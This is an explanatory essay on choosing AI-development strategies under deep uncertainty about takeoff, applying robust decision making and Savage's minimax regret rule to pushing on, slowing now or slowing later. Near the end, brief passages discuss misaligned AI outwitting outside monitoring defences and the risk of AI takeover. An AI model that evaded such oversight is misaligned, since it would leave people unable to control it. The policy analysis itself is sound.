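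| Effect of hurrying on takeoff | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months shorter | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| No change | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 6 months longer | Fails | Fails | Pays | Pays |
| 12 months longer | Fails | Pays | Pays | Pays |

In the top two rows, the strategy fails whatever the value of *k*. A defender of pushing on should therefore focus less on showing that time during takeoff is valuable and more on showing that hurrying would provide more of it. The strategy could also be revised so that a company hurries only in ways it can reverse, and stops if the evidence points to the top two rows. This helps less than it would for a water agency, because the company can't recover the months before AGI that it has already given up.

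### What would sink the case for slowing now?

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose and lists the consequences of a mistake in each direction. If governments wrongly reject the treaty and keep developing AI, the result is human extinction. If they wrongly halt development, their countries lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind countries that reject or break the treaty. Governments could also make a different kind of mistake by signing a treaty that collapses after a few years.

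| Assumption | Does slowing now fail without it? | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The countries that could build AGI take part, or those outside stay well behind | Yes | Developers outside the agreement close the gap |
| The limits last, or companies cannot catch up quickly when they end | Yes, if AGI is near | Unused chips pile up and governments have no plan for lifting the limits gradually |
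| Researchers and governments use the extra time well | Yes | A year passes with no trained inspectors and no better safety methods |
| Governments can end the limits once AI is safe enough | Yes, for anyone who wants AGI eventually | Governments cannot agree on what developers would have to demonstrate |

We can apply the same four values of *k* to the two-year halt that illustrated the compute overhang. The halt does good at all four values if companies regain at most half of the lost progress, but at none if they regain all of it, so supporters of a halt should worry most about how it ends.

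Showing that one strategy fails doesn't show that the other is right, though people on each side often argue as if it did. If hurrying would not lengthen takeoff, and companies would catch up completely after a halt, both hurrying and halting do worse than carrying on at the present pace for all four values of *k*.

### How far have these methods got with AI?

No one appears to have published a full study that tests three strategies (pushing on, slowing now and slowing later) across a wide range of takeoff futures. The existing work consists of recommendations, some outlines, and models that analysts built for other purposes.

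Since 2022, supporters of these methods have argued in talks and online posts that the methods are well suited to AI governance. The most detailed outlines propose simulating governments, companies and the public as agents, each with its own goals, and then searching for policies that hold up across tens of thousands of scenarios. A 2026 proposal is for an open-source model that research groups could adapt to test their own plans. These outlines describe how to build such models but contain no results about takeoff.

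*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments use Robust Decision Making to choose which emergency capabilities to build. It favours capabilities that are valuable in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones. It also recommends that governments review their choices whenever events pass signposts agreed beforehand. According to the paper, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency already works out which capabilities a range of disasters would require, and applying this to AI "demands little new" beyond a broad and representative set of scenarios. That may be true of preparing for a cyberattack, but choosing a representative set of scenarios is most of the problem in planning for takeoff.

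Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, applies ideas from the same field to organisations' growing use of language models for help with policy and strategy. In 2024 there was little evidence that the models were good at this, and if many organisations rely on similar models, they may make the same mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the risk of shared mistakes remains, and a study that used AI to invent possible futures would face it too.

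Existing takeoff models could provide much of what a full study needs. Davidson's simulations already vary the inputs, but he used them to estimate how long takeoff would last, not to find out when a strategy fails. The AI Futures Project has compared limits on compute with waiting periods, but only within its own model. A full study would need several models, since forecasters disagree about which one is right, and it would have to include the behaviour of rivals and governments. It would also need an agreed definition of failure. The Californian agency could define failure as a 20% cost overrun, but people who disagree about how much future generations count may never agree on a similar threshold for AI.

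### Do the odds hide in the choice of futures?

Some philosophers think we should still estimate the odds. Mogensen and Thorstad cite John Broome, who argues that even when the evidence on climate change does not settle the probabilities, governments should make their best guess and choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the average result weighted by those probabilities. The usual objection is that a policy that looks best on one guess may be poor or catastrophic on others that fit the evidence equally well. The forum essay *How to think about an uncertain future* similarly argues that expected value is suitable for comparing health charities backed by good evidence, but is often the wrong tool for the long-term future.

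A small change in a best guess can reverse the choice of strategy. Under the illustrative scores used earlier for the four takeoff scenarios, short timelines scored better only if they raised the chance of a slow takeoff by more than 25 percentage points. Someone who guesses 30 will favour short timelines and someone who guesses 20 will oppose them, though nobody can measure the effect nearly that precisely.

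Robust satisficing, the main alternative, recommends the strategy that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. Defenders of expected value answer that this implicitly assigns odds, because saying that a strategy works in more futures requires counting them, and counting gives each future a weight. In the grid for pushing on, hurrying is worthwhile in 5 of 16 futures, or 31%, but that share can change without any new evidence. An analyst who is sure that hurrying lengthens takeoff would leave out the top two rows, and the share would rise to 5 of 8, or 63%. Another analyst might keep all four rows and add one in which takeoff lasts three months longer, where hurrying is worthwhile only if *k* is 12. The share would then be 6 of 20, or 30%.

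Supporters can count probability estimates instead of futures. Suppose three experts put the chance of a fast takeoff at 10%, 40% and 70%, and a strategy is good enough on the first two estimates. It then passes on two out of three. But if each estimate has a one-third chance of being correct, the overall chance of a fast takeoff is

(10% + 40% + 70%) / 3 = 40%,

and the single probability that the method was supposed to avoid is back.

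Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. The calculation assumes that one of the estimates is correct and treats each weight as the chance that its estimate is the correct one. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, the reasonable attitude is the whole range from 10% to 70%, with no correct number within it. On this view, the count measures how much of the range supports a strategy, which is not a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade, partly because supporters of robust methods often call the odds "unknown", as if correct odds existed. They also concede that the reply is much weaker when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

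That concession matters for takeoff, where analysts would mostly be counting futures. The critics are right that a bare count implicitly assigns probabilities to those futures. But the count is the least useful result of the analysis. A more useful result is that pushing on fails whenever hurrying does not lengthen takeoff. This holds however many rows the grid has, as long as at least one row covers that case.

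Analysts can easily leave out a future that would change their conclusion. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government began to guarantee insurers against very large losses from terrorism. When Congress considered renewing the guarantee in 2007, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office calculated that it would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that both had assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions, including that one, and found that at almost any other level of compensation the guarantee would save taxpayers money. A study of AI pauses could go wrong in the same way if it included only pauses that end gradually, or only pauses that end overnight.

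Helgeson argues that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in setting up the problem, before anyone applies a rule for choosing. A study of four reservoirs in Vietnam found that small changes in how the analysts defined good performance led to significantly different sets of best operating rules. The strategy that analysts test first also affects the analysis, because they select the futures most important to that strategy's success. Analysts who start with pushing on will focus on whether hurrying lengthens takeoff, while those who start with slowing now will focus on how a halt ends. One remedy is to repeat the analysis starting from each strategy, though Helgeson notes that this fits poorly with the usual view that a decision should have one final description.

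Supporters also disagree about what counts as doing well enough. RAND's analysts often use regret, which compares a strategy with the best available alternative. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, arguing that a future in which everyone dies is a catastrophe even if no available choice could have prevented it. But a fixed standard treats a narrow miss and a disaster as the same kind of failure. For AI, analysts would need at least two standards, one for an acceptable outcome and one for survival.

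*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* suggests that much of the dispute comes from confusing a standard for judging decisions with a method for making them. Someone might accept that the best actions are those with the highest expected value and still think it wrong to calculate the value of every kindness to their family, because people who do that become cold and lose their family's trust. Similarly, a government whose officials cannot agree on the odds may reach better decisions by looking for ways a plan could fail than by arguing over probabilities. Whether it does is still an open question because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the methods are too new for anyone to have seen their long-run results.

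The two approaches can also work together. A study of climate policy that Mogensen and Thorstad describe compared a carbon tax alone with a tax plus subsidies for new technology. The analysts mapped which policy was better for every combination of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for an economy that does not behave as standard theory predicts. The combined policy was better when both probabilities were moderate or high, so officials who disagreed about the exact figures could still favor the same policy. A similar map for takeoff would show how likely it must be that hurrying would lengthen takeoff, and how likely it must be that a halt would end well, for each strategy to be worth its downsides.

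## How should the regret of guessing wrong be weighed?

A government that cannot put odds on how takeoff will go can still ask how much it would lose by choosing the wrong strategy. Decision theorists call this loss regret, and measure it as the gap between what a strategy achieves in a given state of the world and what the best available strategy would have achieved there. Under the minimax regret rule, the government would choose the strategy whose largest regret across the possible states is smallest.

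### Savage's ladder

The American statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule around 1950 to repair an earlier one by Abraham Wald. Under Wald's rule, people choose the action whose worst result is least bad. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, tests this rule on someone whose ladder may be defective. If he buys a new ladder, he loses 1 unit of value whether or not the old one is defective. If he uses the old one, he loses 10 units if it is defective, because he gets hurt, and gains 1 unit if it is sound. Under Wald's rule he buys a new ladder, because the worst result is then a loss of 1 rather than 10.

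Wald's rule runs into trouble when he can test the old ladder. Suppose a free test is right 95% of the time. If he follows it and the ladder is defective, he loses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 units on average, which is more than the 1 unit he loses by throwing the ladder away. Under the rule, he therefore ignores the test and throws the ladder away even when it is very probably sound.

Regret gives a more sensible answer. Replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2, because he loses 1 when he could have gained 1. Using a defective ladder has a regret of 9. If he follows the test, his average regret is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 if it is sound. He does better to follow the test than to always buy a new ladder, because his largest average regret is 0.45 rather than 2.

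Wald's rule has a similar flaw when one state of the world is bad whatever anyone does. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) gives an example in which one action yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while another yields 1 and 10. Wald's rule favours the second action, which gives up 10 in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. The largest regret is 1 for the first action and 10 for the second, so the regret rule favours the first. A planner who thinks alignment might be nearly impossible faces this kind of choice. If the planner looked only at that worst case, they would give up a good chance of success in every other case for a tiny improvement in that one.

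Savage found the word "regret" "charged with emotion" and disliked it because it suggests that people will find out what they lost. With AI they often won't find out; for example, a government that hurries and survives never learns how waiting would have turned out.

### Three strategies and two states

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each percentage is the chance of a good outcome, with the regret in brackets. If the compute overhang matters, slowing AI now leads to a dangerous jump later. If it does not, the benefit of the extra time outweighs the harm from any jump.

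| | Overhang matters | Overhang does not matter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Push on** | 70% (0) | 40% (30) | 30 |
| **Slow now** | 50% (20) | 70% (0) | 20 |
| **Slow later** | 65% (5) | 60% (10) | 10 |

The regret rule selects "slow later", even though it isn't the best strategy in either state. It comes within 5 points of "push on" where that is the right strategy, and within 10 points of "slow now" where that is. Robust satisficing would also select it if a good enough result meant at least 55%.

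Savage also lets people choose at random. A lottery with a 20% chance of slow now and an 80% chance of slow later has an average regret of 8 in either state, slightly less than 10. Few people would let a government set AI policy by lottery, so the comparisons below leave this option out.

Two states are a coarse description of the future. Helgeson describes an analysis of Boston's water supply that divided future climates by whether the existing reservoirs would be at least 95% reliable. Climate scientists then have to judge the odds of only two states, but each state covers a wide range of futures.

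"Overhang matters" also covers different futures. Suppose slow now scores 60% if the overhang is mild and 40% if it is severe, while push on scores 70% in both cases. Slow now then has a regret of 30 points in the severe case, as high as the largest regret for push on. The table doesn't show this because it uses slow now's average score of 50%.

### What expected value says

If people can agree on the chance *p* that the overhang matters, they can calculate the average score of each strategy instead:

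- push on: 40 + 30*p*
- slow now: 70 − 20*p*
- slow later: 60 + 5*p*

| Chance that the overhang matters | Push on | Slow now | Slow later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41.5 | 69 | 60.25 |
| 30% | 49 | 64 | 61.5 |
| 50% | 55 | 60 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 67 | 52 | 64.5 |

Slow now is best if *p* is below 40%, slow later if it is between 40% and 80%, and push on if it is above 80%. AI Impacts searched history for examples of an overhang and found no good ones, which is some reason to put *p* below 50%. Nobody can say whether *p* is above or below 40%, but with these scores that matters little, because slow later scores 2.5 points less than slow now if *p* is 30% and 2.5 points more if it is 50%.

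The regret rule does worse when the evidence is clear. If *p* is 5%, slow now scores almost 9 points more than slow later, yet the regret rule still favours slow later because it doesn't use the odds. Savage's example is an even-money bet, offered in the 1950s, that American cars would have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970. Anyone sensible would have bet against it, but someone following the regret rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet.

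Savage therefore defends the rule only when its largest regret is quite small compared with what people could lose by choosing other serious options, in states that are not far-fetched. Someone who follows the rule can then tell a critic that they will lose little at most, and the critic cannot promise the same. In the AI example, the largest regret from slowing later is a third of the largest regret from pushing on. But it is still a 10-point drop in the chance of a good future for humanity, which is not small, so anyone with real evidence about the odds should use that evidence.

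### What if the steering fails?

The scores so far hold only if each strategy works as its supporters intend. Push on scores 70% only if hurrying produces a slow takeoff, and no company can guarantee that. Suppose that when the overhang matters, push on has a chance *s* of producing a slow takeoff. It scores 70% if it succeeds and 40% if it doesn't, so its average score is (40 + 30*s*)%. That is below slow later's 65% whenever *s* is below 5/6 (about 83%).

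Slow later scores 20 points more than push on when the overhang does not matter. If *s* is below five sixths, slow later also scores more when the overhang does matter, so no estimate of *p* can make push on the right choice. Supporters of push on would need to show that hurrying slows takeoff very reliably, but existing takeoff models mostly suggest that it doesn't slow takeoff at all.

Slow later should be tested in the same way, because when the time comes, governments may fail to agree, or companies may fear their rivals too much to stop. Suppose the late slowdown fails half the time, and when it fails, slow later scores 50% if the overhang matters and 35% if it does not. Its average scores fall to 57.5% and 47.5%. If push on and slow now still work as intended, slow later's largest regret rises to 22.5 points, and slow now wins with a largest regret of 20. Slow later loses its lead once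 the chance of failure passes 40%.

An unreliable "slow later" strategy does even worse when judged by expected value. If it has a 50% chance of failing, it is not the best strategy at any value of *p*. "Slow now" is best when *p* is below 60%, and "push on" is best when it is above 60%.

An early slowdown can also fail. Suppose it collapses half the time, and "slow now" then scores 50% if the overhang does not matter and 30% if it does, because companies catch up all at once. The next table gives each strategy a 50% chance of failure.

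| | Overhang matters | Overhang does not matter | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Push on** | 55% | 40% | 20 |
| **Slow now** | 40% | 60% | 17.5 |
| **Slow later** | 57.5% | 47.5% | 12.5 |

Slow later is ahead again. An analyst who allows for failure in only one strategy can therefore make that strategy look bad without learning anything about the others.

Averaging successes and failures makes sense only if people agree on the chance of failure. If they don't, each failure has to count as a separate state of the world. The largest regrets are then 30 for push on, 40 for slow now and 35 for slow later. Push on wins because failure doesn't raise its largest regret, which was already 30 when everything went to plan. The same scores can therefore favor any of the three strategies, depending on how the analyst treats failure.

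### A new option can reverse the choice

Under the regret rule, adding an option that nobody adopts can change the choice between the others. Suppose a government is choosing only between pushing on and slowing now, with their original scores. Someone then proposes a crash programme that scores 95% if the overhang matters and 10% if it does not.

| | Overhang matters | Overhang does not matter | Largest regret before the proposal | Largest regret after it |
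|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push on** | 70% | 40% | 30 | 30 |
| **Slow now** | 50% | 70% | 20 | 45 |
| **Crash programme** | 95% | 10% | | 60 |

Before the crash programme is proposed, "slow now" has the smallest maximum regret. Afterwards, "push on" has the smallest, because "slow now" falls 45 points short of the crash programme when the overhang matters. The ranking changes even though "push on" and "slow now" are the same as before and the government rejects the crash programme. If "slow later" is also available, it ties with "push on" at a maximum regret of 30 points, but "push on" beats it if the crash programme scores 96%.

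The statistician Herman Chernoff discovered this problem soon after Savage proposed the rule. In *A Conversation with Herman Chernoff* (Bather, 1996), he explains that the rule might select *a* from the options *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, but select *b* once *d* was no longer available. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow had set for sensible choices. Chernoff recalls that Savage briefly argued that the example proved how good the rule was. Savage then admitted that the rule was wrong and suggested turning to the work of Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as personal degrees of belief.

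In his book, Savage compares the problem to a customer who tells the butcher that, since the shop has geese, he will take a duck instead of a chicken. He agrees that it would be absurd to call the result the best choice, but says he knows of nobody who claims that the rule finds it. He regards the rule as a rough guide for cases where people's judgments of the odds are too vague to use. He adds that someone who could rank every option consistently would in effect already have probabilities and wouldn't need the rule.

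On that reply, the rule can still serve as a rough guide but no longer defines rational choice. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, reports that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". Savage had hoped it would give an almost universal way to draw conclusions without assuming any odds.

Other rules have flaws too. In *Games Against Nature*, a RAND memorandum, Milnor (1951) compared such rules by listing properties that a good rule might have. Puppe and Schlag, restating Milnor's results, explain that the regret rule lacks the property Chernoff cared about. Wald's rule has it, because an option's worst result doesn't depend on the other options, but people who follow Wald's rule ignore the ladder test.

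The regret rule does satisfy a weaker condition, that a new option cannot change how the existing ones rank unless it beats all of them in at least one state. If the crash programme scored 70% and 10%, it would not change how the other options rank. Puppe and Schlag prove that the regret rule is the only rule that satisfies this condition and several other reasonable ones, provided that the possible outcomes in different states overlap.

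Another condition is that splitting a state into two identical copies makes no difference. Assigning equal odds to every state violates this condition. With two states, the overhang has a 50% chance of mattering, and slow later is best. If an analyst lists "overhang does not matter" twice, once for each of two possible reasons, the chance that it matters falls to a third. Slow now then beats slow later, 63.3 to 61.7, even though the analyst has learned nothing new.

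Chernoff, in *A career in statistics*, recalls looking for a rule with every property an objective scientist should want. No rule had them all, and when he dropped one requirement, the only rule left was to treat all states as equally likely. He concluded that there could be no objective way of doing science, and held the result back for a few years, hoping time would resolve the issue. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight properties that a rule could satisfy. No commonly used rule has all eight. An iterated version of the regret rule does, but only for problems that meet certain conditions.

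In AI policy, someone could change the recommendation by proposing an unrealistically good option. The remedy is to account for the chance that new options fail, too. If the crash programme has only a 50% chance of working when the overhang matters, and scores 10% if it fails, its average score in that state is 52.5%. It is then not the best option in either state, so it cannot affect the choice between the others.

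### A compromise between people who disagree

Chernoff's objection is weaker when a group uses the rule to find a compromise. Savage imagines a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available and settles on duck. The change is reasonable because the members who want goose now have more to give up by accepting chicken. Savage had already defended the rule this way in 1951 when, according to Giocoli, he argued that groups should minimise "the greatest violence done to anyone's opinion".

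This version suits a dispute in which the sides disagree about the odds. Suppose three officials accept the original scores but put the chance that the overhang matters at 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows how many points each official thinks the group would lose by not adopting the strategy he or she considers best.

| | Official who says 10% | Official who says 50% | Official who says 90% | Largest loss |
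|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push on** | 25 | 7.5 | 0 | 25 |
| **Slow now** | 0 | 2.5 | 15 | 15 |
| **Slow later** | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Slow later is the best compromise, since no official thinks choosing it would lose more than 7.5 points. But Savage calls this version of the rule "flagrantly undemocratic". If 98 officials said 10%, one said 50% and one said 90%, the result would be the same. Officials might also lie about their beliefs to sway the decision, and someone has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to count.

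New evidence may also make one party want to abandon a compromise. Savage describes two people, Peter and Paul, who must place a joint bet on the result of a vote. Peter is sure that 55% voted in favour, and Paul is sure that 55% voted against. They can agree in advance to bet on whichever side wins a random sample of 1,001 ballots, because each puts the chance that the sample will mislead them at about 0.08%. Once they see the sample, one of them will believe that an unlikely result has committed him to the losing side, and will want to back out.

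An agreement to slow AI later if the evidence calls for it could fail in the same way. A company can sign because it expects tests to show that its AI is safe, while a government signs because it expects them to show the opposite. Whichever side is disappointed may then say the tests were flawed, so the agreement needs a way to hold both sides to it after the results are known.

### What can people undo?

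The original table treats all bad outcomes alike, but people can recover from only some of them. Extinction is permanent, while a government that slows AI unnecessarily can usually speed it up again. Suppose the bad outcomes include the following chances of extinction, which are also invented. A strategy's regret in each state is now its extra chance of extinction compared with the safest strategy in that state.

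| | Extinction if the overhang matters | Extinction if it does not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Push on** | 10% | 40% | 35 |
| **Slow now** | 25% | 5% | 15 |
| **Slow later** | 15% | 22% | 17 |

Someone who cares only about extinction would choose slow now, while someone who counts all bad outcomes equally would choose slow later. But the permanence of extinction is not always a reason to slow down early. If slow now carried a 30% chance of extinction when the overhang matters, its largest regret would be 20, and slow later would be the better choice on this measure too.

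A reversible strategy also lets people learn before they commit, an advantage economists call option value. Suppose a year of research could reveal with 90% reliability whether the overhang matters. A government could wait for the result, then push on if the overhang seems to matter and slow down if it doesn't. Ignoring any harm from waiting, this strategy would score 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50 = 68% if the overhang matters and 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 = 67% if it does not. The largest regret is 3 points. At even odds the average is 67.5%, which is 5 points better than slow later, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers that average by less than 5 points.

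Savage thought that any case for the regret rule depends on easily obtained observations of this kind, because they make small regrets possible. Research on the overhang could be worth a lot even if it were much less reliable, since being right more than two thirds of the time would bring the largest regret below slow later's 10. But such evidence is hard to get, and the choice has to remain open while people wait for it. If companies develop AI at full speed during the year of research, the government can't get that year back.

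Delay is not fully reversible either. People who die while waiting for better medicine cannot be brought back, and Bostrom bases his case for moving quickly to AGI on this. A pause can also become permanent. The nuclear powers suspended tests in 1958 and resumed them in 1961, but the treaty they signed in 1963 still bans all tests except those underground. That ban is widely welcomed, but a permanent ban on advanced AI would deprive future generations of whatever good the technology could have done.

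Even a small chance of a permanent ban can change the choice when two strategies are close. In the case where a late slowdown fails half the time, slow now has a largest regret of 20 and slow later has one of 22.5. If one early slowdown in 20 turns into a permanent ban, which scores 30% in both states, slow now's largest regret rises to 21. Slow later's falls to 20.5 because slow now is a weaker alternative than before, so slow later becomes the better choice.

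### Are the costs of being wrong unequal?

People who want governments to plan for early AGI often argue that preparing too little is far worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes in their 2026 RAND report. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, regulation may become chaotic, and countries with better plans may take the lead. If the change doesn't come until 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for skilled staff and for ways to test and monitor AI, all of which are useful anyway.

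On the other hand, money spent on speculative dangers cannot go to present problems or useful applications of AI. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and prevent people from using AI for defence. They can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so officials may give them too little weight compared with a vivid disaster.

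Savage's complaint about the word "regret" applies here. Officials may worry more about a disaster that voters would blame on them than about an equally large loss that nobody would notice. Savage's definition of regret counts both in full. This corrects a bias against new technology when the unnoticed losses are cures that come too late. It also corrects the opposite bias when a company takes a gamble, happens to survive and treats its survival as proof that the gamble was wise.

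Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any amount of precaution, since someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Comparing the benefit of each extra measure with its cost limits this. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening. Three measures, taken in turn, cost 1 unit each and cut the chance to 6%, then 5%, then 4.8%. They prevent 4 units, 1 unit and 0.2 units of expected harm, so the first is worth its cost, the second breaks even and the third isn't worth it. But anyone who regards extinction as infinitely bad would approve the third measure too, and every later one that reduced the risk at all.

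RAND's report resolves the dispute differently for each policy area. For security and dangerous capabilities, it recommends that governments assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. Support for research and training should continue whatever the timelines. Governments can adjust help for workers as job losses appear, but they need to build the programmes in advance because retraining schemes and unemployment insurance take years to set up.

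These recommendations are mostly about preparation, which takes few resources compared with the harm it might prevent. A team that can test models for dangerous abilities, for example, is useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The same reasoning doesn't apply to changing the speed of AI development. A five-year halt could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also postpone cures for millions of people or end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Hurrying can also do great harm if it brings AGI sooner without making takeoff slower. Supporters of either course therefore need evidence of how large and how likely each loss is before they claim that mistakes in one direction are worse.

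## Which strategies hold up without a preferred scenario?

Some options do well enough in many possible futures that governments and companies can pursue them without deciding which takeoff scenario to aim for. These robust options range from hiring more experts, which hardly anyone opposes, to slowing AI development only if certain warning signs appear.

### Measures that are useful on any timeline

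Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Governments will need technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and track what they can do, and forums for coordinating with other countries. These are useful whenever AGI arrives, and even if it comes from a completely different kind of AI.

Other measures make sense only on some timelines. Strict safety requirements that take effect soon make sense if AGI is near, while a wait-and-see approach to helping workers makes sense if it is further off. Suppose a government hires 50 people to test AI models and makes every large developer apply for a licence from 2027. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2050, the testers will still have spent two decades finding faults in ordinary AI, but the licences may have held back harmless products for much of that time. Sarma and colleagues want officials to say openly which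 timeline such a policy is based on, and to review it as evidence comes in.

The advice to keep supporting AI research whatever the timelines is less neutral than it looks. It also covers computing infrastructure, and it aims partly to keep the United States ahead of other countries. That spending may well be useful on every timeline, but it also tends to bring AGI sooner, so people who want to slow down now would object to it.

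### What evidence should prompt action?

AI may be able to do something in a laboratory years before organisations use it widely, and society may take longer still to change. Sarma and colleagues advise matching each policy to the right stage. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it, so testers need access to models before release. Help for workers should respond to job losses and lower wages, which show up only after companies start using AI.

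They suggest tracking five kinds of evidence, each of which bears on a question that forecasters dispute.

| What to track | Example | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Scores on tests where memorised answers don't help | Can current methods lead to AGI? |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does | Could takeoff be fast? |
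| Economic effects | Productivity, and how many companies go beyond trials | How quickly does AI spread once it is capable? |
| Investment in compute | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still produce better models | Are returns to scale diminishing? |
| Abilities that affect national security | Tests of hacking, biological knowledge and autonomous operation | Can AI carry out dangerous tasks or only describe them? |

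Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that lead to a review of existing plans, and they warn against treating these indicators as tripwires that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were meant to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. The right response may also depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

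The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the milestones changed little because nobody had committed to doing anything when AI reached them. Without a deadline, people can keep reviewing a question instead of acting on it.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence is coming. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that evidence is unlikely to settle this dispute soon. They also think a compromise between the two views would fail, because protecting against one danger can make another worse. If only a few companies have powerful AI, governments can watch them more easily, but those companies gain power over everyone else, and a flaw in one model can affect thousands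 of products.

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the paper's main assumptions are wrong. Its central proposal is resilience, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage when something unexpected happens. The table shows how the paper's four groups of measures would do in each kind of future.

| Measures | Examples | If AI develops gradually | If superintelligence arrives |
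|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | A free press, fair labour markets | Helpful | Helpful |
| Building knowledge and institutions | Research on risks, transparency rules, expertise in government | Helpful | Helpful |
| Warning and defence | Early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helpful | Helpful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Competition, openly released models, several regulators | Helpful | Might make AI harder to control |

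Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They would cautiously pursue the fourth as well and change course if necessary. This fits badly with their own rule because, although a government can merge its regulators again, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They could answer that open models are only months behind closed ones, so withholding them gains little.

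In a follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan use cybersecurity as a precedent. For years, programs have searched software for flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download these programs, but so could defenders, who had better access to their own systems and used the programs to find flaws and fix them. Even so, in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI to help schools, hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses. They also want better checks on orders for synthetic biological materials. These checks would work even against attackers who had never used AI.

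In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why such preparation is urgent. The first model with a dangerous ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later a model with the same ability can often run on a good gaming chip. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer. Companies can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and better forecasts let defenders start preparing sooner.

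Suppose hospitals need 12 months to protect themselves against a new hacking ability, and attackers get it 6 months after it first appears. If hospitals start preparing only when it appears, they are exposed for 6 months. They could close that gap if forecasters warned them 4 months in advance and companies delayed wider access by 2 months.

Some harms will get through, so resilience also includes recovery. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use of AI from those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. A hospital might keep patient records off the internet, monitor its network for intruders and practise working on paper.

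Preparing for surprises is also safer than preparing only for the harms that experts predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the harmful effects of some chatbots on their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

### Would resilience come too late?

People who expect a fast takeoff accept many of these measures but doubt that they would be enough. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, several of them argue that monitoring and outside defences suit the early stages, when AI is close to human ability, and could buy time for better solutions. They compare using such defences against far more capable AI to relying on a strong password against Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. A spy agency has to secure its computers, but it also needs loyal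 staff, and the AI equivalent of that loyalty is alignment. If the defenders' AI and the attackers' AI are both misaligned, giving the defenders more AI doesn't protect anyone.

They also object to setting aside risks because they are speculative, as Narayanan and Kapoor tend to do with catastrophic misalignment. In early March 2020, some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to worry about because nobody had proved that the new coronavirus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. It would have been wiser to act on the best available guess than to wait for proof, which came too late.

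Speed matters even if people control the AI. Suppose society can prepare for one new dangerous ability every three months. If AI gains two such abilities a year, society keeps up easily. If it gains one a month, 12 arrive in the first year and society can prepare for only 4 of them. Toner concedes much of this, and doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She doesn't offer adaptation buffers as an answer to AI takeover.

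Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI cannot remove the obstacles to its own progress just by improving its technical design, because it also needs real-world experience. They admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. METR has evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. That speedup is far from recursive self-improvement, but it should make Narayanan and Kapoor less confident.

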